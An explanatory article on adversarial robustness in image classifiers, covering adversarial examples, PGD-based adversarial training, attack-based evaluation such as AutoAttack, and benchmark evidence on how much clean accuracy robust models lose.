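# Does adversarial robustness improve or harm general capabilities? The evidence from image classifiers

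## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the measures of performance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "panda" or "fire engine", from a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. They contain millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using pictures that people have labelled. The network receives each picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score.

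Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label a picture correctly even when someone has altered it slightly to make the classifier fail. Standard models, meaning classifiers trained in the usual way, have very little of it. Robust models are trained in a special way that usually makes them worse on ordinary pictures and has more mixed effects on other measures of performance. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a gain in robustness is itself a gain in capability.

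### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

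Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a weighted sum is enough to explain adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "panda" by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight, and raise every input with a negative weight, by a small amount ε. Each change lowers the score, and the total drop is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

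For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 (about 3% of the range) and m is 0.001. With 150,528 inputs, the score falls by 150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001, or about 4.7. If the score is the log-odds of "panda" against a single alternative, that drop takes the classifier's confidence in "panda" from 90% to about 7%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.001 and a coin flip decides the direction of each input's change, the score typically moves by about 0.01.

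This explains why linear models are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same explanation applies to deep networks, whose components behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, and they showed that an attack built on this assumption works. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts it. The sum above therefore shows that many small changes together can be enough to fool a model, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

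### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the image are allowed. Researchers usually assume the worst, a "white-box" attacker who has the whole network, including its weights. A "black-box" attacker sees only the network's outputs. To limit the changes, researchers choose a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed.

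Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same budget allows larger changes to a few values or smaller changes to all of them.

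Most of the measurements use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The customary budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the two CIFAR sets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range.

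Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the field chose these budgets so that the picture's true label should stay the same. They also acknowledge that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or colour shift can fall far outside the budget even though anyone could still recognise the object.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Those changes include leaving the image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also means little unless the budget is stated. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from the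 MNIST dataset against attacks with a fixed budget, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that budget.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label y. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, generating fresh ones as the model changed. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into one min-max objective:

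$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each picture x, the inner "max" is the largest loss that any change δ in the allowed set Δ can produce. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Without the inner "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

Finding the exact worst δ is out of reach for networks of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture indicates, for every input value, whether raising it would raise the loss. PGD moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget (the projection, written Π), and repeats:

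$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. In a training step on a picture of a frog, for example, this budget keeps a colour value of 120 between 112 and 128.

1. The algorithm starts from a random point within the budget, which puts our value at, say, 123.
2. It computes the gradient. If raising the value would raise the loss, the value goes to 125, and all the other values in the picture move by 2 in their own harmful directions at the same time.
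3. It computes the gradient again at the new picture. The value goes to 127, then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other values are moving too.
4. After seven rounds the algorithm feeds the altered picture to the network with the label "frog" and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it, exactly as in ordinary training.

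Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack for the next batch of pictures has to be built from scratch against the updated network. Each batch takes seven passes through the network to build the attack and one to update the weights, while ordinary training needs only the update pass.

Step 4 might not serve the objective, because lowering the loss at one bad point could move the worst point somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a classic result from optimization, rules this out for smooth functions and exact maxima, but the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The similar losses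 suggest, but do not prove, that PGD gets near the worst an attacker can do with gradients alone. Nine years later, adversarial training is still a leading defence, according to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026).

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Exact robust accuracy is almost never available, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Every misclassification the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the resulting figure is always an upper bound. How loose the bound is depends on the attack. With the same perturbation budget ε, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty.

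Mądry and colleagues point to a worse error in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on the scale from 0 to 1, after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier could tell what the picture showed.

A related problem can arise when researchers save time by training against a weaker, one-step attack instead of PGD. Teymourian and colleagues describe how accuracy against FGSM can rise sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly 0%. The model has learned to keep the loss low only at the points within the budget that the fixed step reaches, so it would wrongly appear robust if tested only with FGSM.

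PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. The fixed step size often leaves the attack stuck on a plateau. With cross-entropy, the problem arises when a network's scores are very large. The network then assigns its chosen class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its decisions.

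Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it still works where gradients are useless. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

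Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model had a much higher reported accuracy, 66.9%, but fell to 26.93%, and a third fell from 31.4% to zero.

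RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, tests submitted models at the standard budgets. It lists clean and robust accuracy side by side and notes whether a model used extra training data. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found in any evaluation, in case another attack is more effective than AutoAttack. The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence that tend to hamper attacks without making the model more robust: models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimization loop each time they classify a picture. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. They still seem justified for comparing robust models with standard ones, because if a model's robust accuracy later turned out to be overestimated, any loss of clean accuracy would be impossible to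 interpret.

### What robustness can change besides robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether people should always prefer a robust model to a standard one if they are willing to use the extra computing time and data it requires. The answer depends on three measures.

Nearly every paper reports clean accuracy, but usually without comparing it to a standard model's. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, defines the accuracy gap as a robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a stated standard model. The gap is smaller when the standard model has the same architecture as the robust one than when it is the best standard model available. Measured against the best available, the robust models on RobustBench are 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate on average, depending on the dataset and the threat model.

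Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on pictures from a source that differs from the training data. Three relatives of ImageNet serve to measure it:

- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity.
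- ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes, which the makers kept because a common network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- Stylized-ImageNet, by Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, is a repainted ImageNet in which the shapes of objects survive and their original textures do not.

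None of these involves an attacker who tailors a perturbation to the model. ImageNet-C measures average performance over a fixed list of corruptions, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case within a budget, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The word "adversarial" in the title of the ImageNet-A paper refers to how the dataset's makers selected the photographs. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the photographs correctly. DenseNet-121, a standard network that was not used to select them, classifies about 2% correctly.

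The remaining measure is transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. An engineer might take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer, and train it further on a few thousand medical scans. How well this works depends on whether the network's features, the patterns it has learned to detect, are useful for the new task. Clean accuracy on the old task is an imperfect guide to their usefulness. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affect a robust model's loss line up with the parts of the picture a person would look at, while for a standard model they look like noise. A robust model could therefore be less accurate on ImageNet than a standard model and still be a better starting point for another task.

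## How much clean accuracy robust classifiers lose

The accuracy gap depends heavily on which standard model the robust one is compared with. For *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the usual budget of 4/255 in ℓ∞. It classifies 64.02% of unaltered test images correctly, and 34.96% under attack, according to the copy of RobustBench's results on PyPI.

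Bunzel compiled the standard accuracies needed for a comparison, mostly from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published models by benchmark score. The figures for matching architectures come from software libraries and the papers that introduced those architectures.

| Standard model in the comparison | Its clean accuracy | Gap for the robust ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on record | 91.00% | −26.98 |
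| Best published by 2020 | 90.20% | −26.18 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85% | −25.83 |
| Median of all entries | 82.60% | −18.58 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | −12.11 |

The gap to the best model on record is more than twice the gap to a standard ResNet-50. The smaller gap is fairly well established. It is 12.50 points against RobustBench's standard ResNet-50, which scores 76.52%. Salman and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 with the same recipe as the robust one and measured a gap of 11.94 points. Bunzel's largest matched gap on ImageNet, 20.51 points, fits a robust ResNet-50 with 55.62% clean accuracy, which implies a similar baseline of 76.13%.

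Someone free to deploy any model loses 27 points of clean accuracy by choosing this robust ResNet-50 over CoCa, the best standard model. Most of that gap has nothing to do with robustness, because CoCa is a much larger network pretrained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. With everything else held the same, adversarial training lowers the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 12 points.

### The gap across 186 models

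Bunzel's VanillaBench benchmark repeats the comparison for 186 models that RobustBench lists under four threat models. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points.

| Threat model | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to best of same year | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
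| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year barely changes the accuracy gap, because standard models' accuracy on these datasets peaked early. On CIFAR-10, the record was already 99.37% in 2019 and has been 99.50% since 2020. Using the median standard model instead of the best changes the gap most on ImageNet, where the 105 standard entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%.

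Comparing losses in percentage points can mislead when datasets differ in difficulty, because a larger loss in points can be a smaller relative increase in errors. In Bunzel's baselines, a standard WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep and ten times the usual width) gets 96.00% on CIFAR-10, so it mislabels 4 pictures in 100. A robust model 8 points lower mislabels 12, three times as many. On CIFAR-100 the same standard network gets 80.75%, and a loss of 14 points raises its errors from about 19 in 100 to 33, which is less than double.

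The most robust models are also more accurate on clean images than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the ten models with the highest robust accuracy average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 robust models. These ten tend to have large networks and a great deal of training data, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy. The first entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, for example, used 300 million synthetic images. Even so, the ten most robust models under each threat model average 5.7 to 21.2 points lower clean accuracy than the best standard model, and 4.6 to 15.1 points lower than the median standard model.

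The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed over time, but unevenly. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, which cut the gap to the year's best standard model from about 30 points to about 14. Part of that rise came from a change of architecture, because the 2020 models were all ResNets or wider versions of them. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the mean gap fell from about 15 points to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024.

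### Problems with the baselines

Bunzel recalculated the best and median figures without models that used extra training data, and the best score stayed the same on all three datasets. On ImageNet this cannot be right, because the best score of 91.00% belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images. Bunzel relied on a Papers with Code label to exclude such models and acknowledges that the label is imperfect. The "no extra data" comparison therefore does not remove the advantage of large-scale pretraining on ImageNet, and probably does not remove it on the CIFAR datasets either.

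Matching architectures avoids much of this problem but introduces others. Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those matches are proxies, which are related networks used when the model's own architecture has no published standard accuracy. For example, a WideResNet-70-16 is assigned the standard accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

One of Bunzel's proxy scores for CIFAR-100 looks like an error, probably a CIFAR-10 score used by mistake. Bunzel puts a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its match, which implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%. The WideResNet-40-8 has exactly that score on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points for another WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, also implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%.

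The mistake would affect the average noticeably, because nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16. If the baseline for all nine were 80.75%, the standard WideResNet-28-10's score, the mean matched gap would shrink from 17.5 points to about 14.0. The gap for exact matches is almost identical, so 14 points is the better estimate for CIFAR-100, though only ten models there have exact matches.

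Counting only exact matches narrows the gap on CIFAR-100 alone, although Bunzel's abstract describes the gap as narrowing to between 4.0 and 14.0 points. The gap widens slightly under both CIFAR-10 threat models and stays the same on ImageNet, where Bunzel classes all 30 matches as exact. That classification is generous, because seven of the ImageNet models (six with modified first layers and one that combines two different networks) have no exact standard counterpart in the usual libraries.

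Published baselines can also be off by a point or two in either direction. Bunzel uses 96.00% as the standard accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but the one that RobustBench tested reaches 94.78%. For ResNet-18, Bunzel uses 93.02%, but Hou and Liu (2026) trained a standard ResNet-18 to 95.09% in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*.

A few robust models score higher than the standard models they are matched with, but given errors of this size, they are not good evidence that adversarial training can leave clean accuracy intact at these budgets. Bunzel counts two, one ahead by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and one ahead by 0.39 points on ImageNet. There are at least four, because three ℓ2 models on the PyPI list score above the 95.34% proxy (95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%). All three are WideResNet-70-16 models compared with a smaller network, and the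 most accurate of them had extra training data. The 0.39-point margin on ImageNet is no larger than the difference between Bunzel's and RobustBench's scores for the same standard ResNet-50.

An opposite bias makes the accuracy loss from adversarial training look smaller than it is. RobustBench lists about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under ℓ∞ as using extra training data, but it doesn't count synthetic images, so the leading model is listed as using no extra data despite its 300 million synthetic images. The standard WideResNets in the comparison had only the dataset's own 50,000 training images. The accuracy gap between matched models can therefore combine a loss from adversarial training with a gain from more data.

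Four of the "robust" models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ are not robust either, with robust accuracy below 2%. Leaving them out would widen the mean gap to the best standard model only from 12.0 points to 12.2, but they can distort the extremes. The smallest gap among exact matches, 2.18 points, belongs to a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and only 1.35% robust accuracy.

Bunzel's captions are less reliable than the tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the mean is 87.49%. The extreme values in the tables agree with RobustBench. The largest CIFAR-10 gap, 54.77 points, belongs to a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which was designed so that its robustness could be proved mathematically.

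VanillaBench also stops at 2024, as do the RobustBench results it draws on. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ and the tables on PyPI contain no later models. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no changes to RobustBench's code repository between 31 March and the end of August 2025. The leaderboard gaps therefore describe the field only up to 2024, and newer record-setting models could have smaller gaps.

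### How the loss grows with the budget

A better-controlled way to measure the loss is to train the same network several times and change only the perturbation budget. Salman and colleagues did this on ImageNet, training every model from scratch for 90 passes through the data. Hou and Liu did it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each network lost relative to its own standard version at each ℓ∞ training budget.

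| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Salman and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 3.66 | 6.33 | 10.16 | 17.30 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 2.07 | 3.75 | 6.70 | 11.94 | 21.27 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | 1.15 | 2.32 | 4.62 | 8.56 | 16.15 |
| **Hou and Liu** | | | | | | |
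| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.09% | – | 2.00 | 3.98 | 6.58 | 11.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37% | – | 0.70 | 2.15 | 4.46 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42% | – | 5.59 | 9.31 | 14.34 | 19.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38% | – | 3.84 | 6.95 | 11.20 | 18.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40% | – | 0.17 | 2.23 | 4.96 | 8.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84% | – | 0.76 | 2.34 | 5.41 | 10.02 |

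Every network loses accuracy at every budget in the table, and loses more as the budget grows. On ImageNet, each doubling of the budget multiplies the loss by 1.6 to 2.0. Hou and Liu attribute the loss to smoother features that no longer capture fine distinctions between classes.

At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 9 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 20 on CIFAR-100. These losses are larger than the exact-match gaps in VanillaBench, about 8 and 14 points, as one would expect if extra data and better recipes offset part of the loss on the leaderboard. Two networks and one training recipe are a small sample, but here the robust and standard models in each comparison had the same training data.

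The table also shows why accuracy losses on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are hard to compare at their usual budgets. Under ℓ∞, VanillaBench has similar matched gaps of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet models only had to resist changes half as large. When Salman and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, its loss in clean accuracy rose from 11.94 to 21.27 points.

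Larger networks mostly lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the WideResNet-50-2 loses about half as much as the ResNet-18. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet, where the wider network loses slightly more but is still far more accurate. The loss also depends on architecture. When Salman and colleagues trained six other networks on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the loss ranged from 11 points for DenseNet-161 to 21 for ShuffleNet, a small network for devices with little computing power.

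In their ℓ2 experiments, all four ResNets they tested stay within 0.7 points of their standard versions at budgets up to 0.05, and a few score slightly higher. The loss is between 1.4 and 4.3 points at a budget of 0.5, and between 13 and 24 points at a budget of 5. An ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to change every value of an ImageNet picture by about 2/255, yet the ResNet-50 loses 13.0 points at that budget, compared with 6.7 for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The ℓ2 attacker can make all the changes that the ℓ∞ attacker can (up to a rounding error), and can also concentrate the whole budget on a few parts of the picture, so the network has to resist more kinds of change.

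The lower clean accuracy buys less if the budget is larger than the attacks that the model will actually face. Hou and Liu tested their models against 20 steps of PGD, with these results for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 2/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.37% | 5.44% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 81.91% | 28.29% |
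| 8/255 | 86.40% | 78.13% | 45.09% |

The model trained at 8/255 has 6.8 points less clean accuracy and, against an attacker limited to 2/255, 3.8 points less robust accuracy. Its extra loss of clean accuracy brings more robustness only against stronger attacks. The amount of clean accuracy lost to robust training therefore varies even for one network and one dataset, and a person choosing a model needs some idea of how large the attacks will be.

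A loss of accuracy on the original dataset does not have to carry over to other uses. Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet models are often better starting points for new tasks than standard ones.

### Uneven losses across classes

An average can also hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, examined a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, which correctly classified 93% of unaltered automobile images but only 65% of unaltered cat images. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 67% and 17%. Class size cannot explain the difference, because every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of images. Xu and colleagues did not find a comparable disparity in standard models.

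The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so the robust model mislabelled about 350 cats and 70 automobiles. The standard ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu trained makes about 490 mistakes across all ten classes. A user who mainly needs to recognise cats would lose far more accuracy than the average gap suggests, while one who needs to recognise automobiles might barely notice a loss. VanillaBench has only averages over all classes, so it doesn't show this difference.

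## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, every network that Hou and Liu or Salman and colleagues trained lost clean accuracy. People who call this loss unavoidable may mean only that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both accurate and robust, which researchers have proved. Or they may mean that photographs are data of this kind, which nobody has proved or ruled out. If photographs are not, an accurate and robust classifier exists and present training fails to find it. There is good evidence that flaws in present training explain at least part of the loss.

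### Data on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues proved their result for invented data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that looks only at x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. But the average of all 10,000 weak features still has mean ηy, while its standard deviation is only 1/√d = 0.01, because the independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average is almost always right (Φ is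 the cumulative normal distribution):

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%$$

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can change each feature by up to 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by that amount, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of x₁, which is either +1 or −1, so the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

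No cleverer classifier escapes this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε ≥ 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95/0.05 × 0.01 = 19%.

The bound holds because no classifier can distinguish some unaltered examples from attacked examples with the opposite label. An input where x₁ is +1 but the weak features have mean −0.03 could be an unaltered example with label −1 whose x₁ is wrong, as it is in 5% of examples. It could also be an attacked example with label +1 whose x₁ is right, as it is in the other 95%.

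A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of unaltered inputs, so it can follow x₁ on at most a fifth of the 5% where x₁ conflicts with the weak features. Under attack, it therefore follows x₁ on at most a fifth of the 95% where x₁ is right, which gives 19%. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, x₁ is wrong too, and getting those right would cause so many errors on unaltered inputs that accuracy under attack still could not exceed 19%.

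The bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly, so extra training data would not raise it. The bound does rise as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the latter.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate between +1 and −1 in stripes of width ε. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always returns +1 is right half the time, with or without an attacker.

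They use the example to introduce a way of splitting robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. In the striped example, the classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%. The constant classifier has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%.

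The same split applies to real networks, such as the WideResNet-28-10 that Hou and Liu trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training at 8/255 cut its boundary error under PGD from 95.4% to 41.3% and raised its natural error from 4.6% to 13.6%.

The equation is true of every classifier, so it doesn't imply that one error must rise when the other falls. A classifier whose decision boundary stays far from all the data could make neither kind of error. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, makes the balance between the two adjustable. It minimises the loss on unaltered pictures plus a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on a perturbed copy. In the striped example, a negligible weight leads to the accurate classifier and an overwhelming one leads to the constant classifier.

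This matters for image classifiers only if photographs resemble the invented data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that they do. The attack in the striped example changes the true label, while the perturbations used on photographs are meant to be imperceptible. A person can therefore classify the altered photographs as well as the originals, which would make the person an accurate and robust classifier.

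Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this argument. They note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, but a robust classifier might still be unable to match the accuracy of the best standard network.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

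Tsipras and colleagues looked for such patterns in MNIST, using linear classifiers. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave them none. A standard classifier trained on only the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness, as in the invented data.

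*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on colour photographs. It defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation.

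Their main experiment trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Using a standard network, compute a small perturbation that makes the network return "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

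In one version they chose the target class at random for each picture. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has pictures from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
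| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the targets are random, what a person sees in the pictures is almost unrelated to the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. In a published response, Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also changed robust features slightly, and that a network could get a small amount of test accuracy from those changes.

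Leakage is a much weaker objection to the version with fixed targets. A network that had learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would label the dogs in the test set as cats. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding each training picture so that it kept the features a robust model used while its other features no longer predicted the label. Standard training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images. When they rebuilt the pictures from a standard model's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

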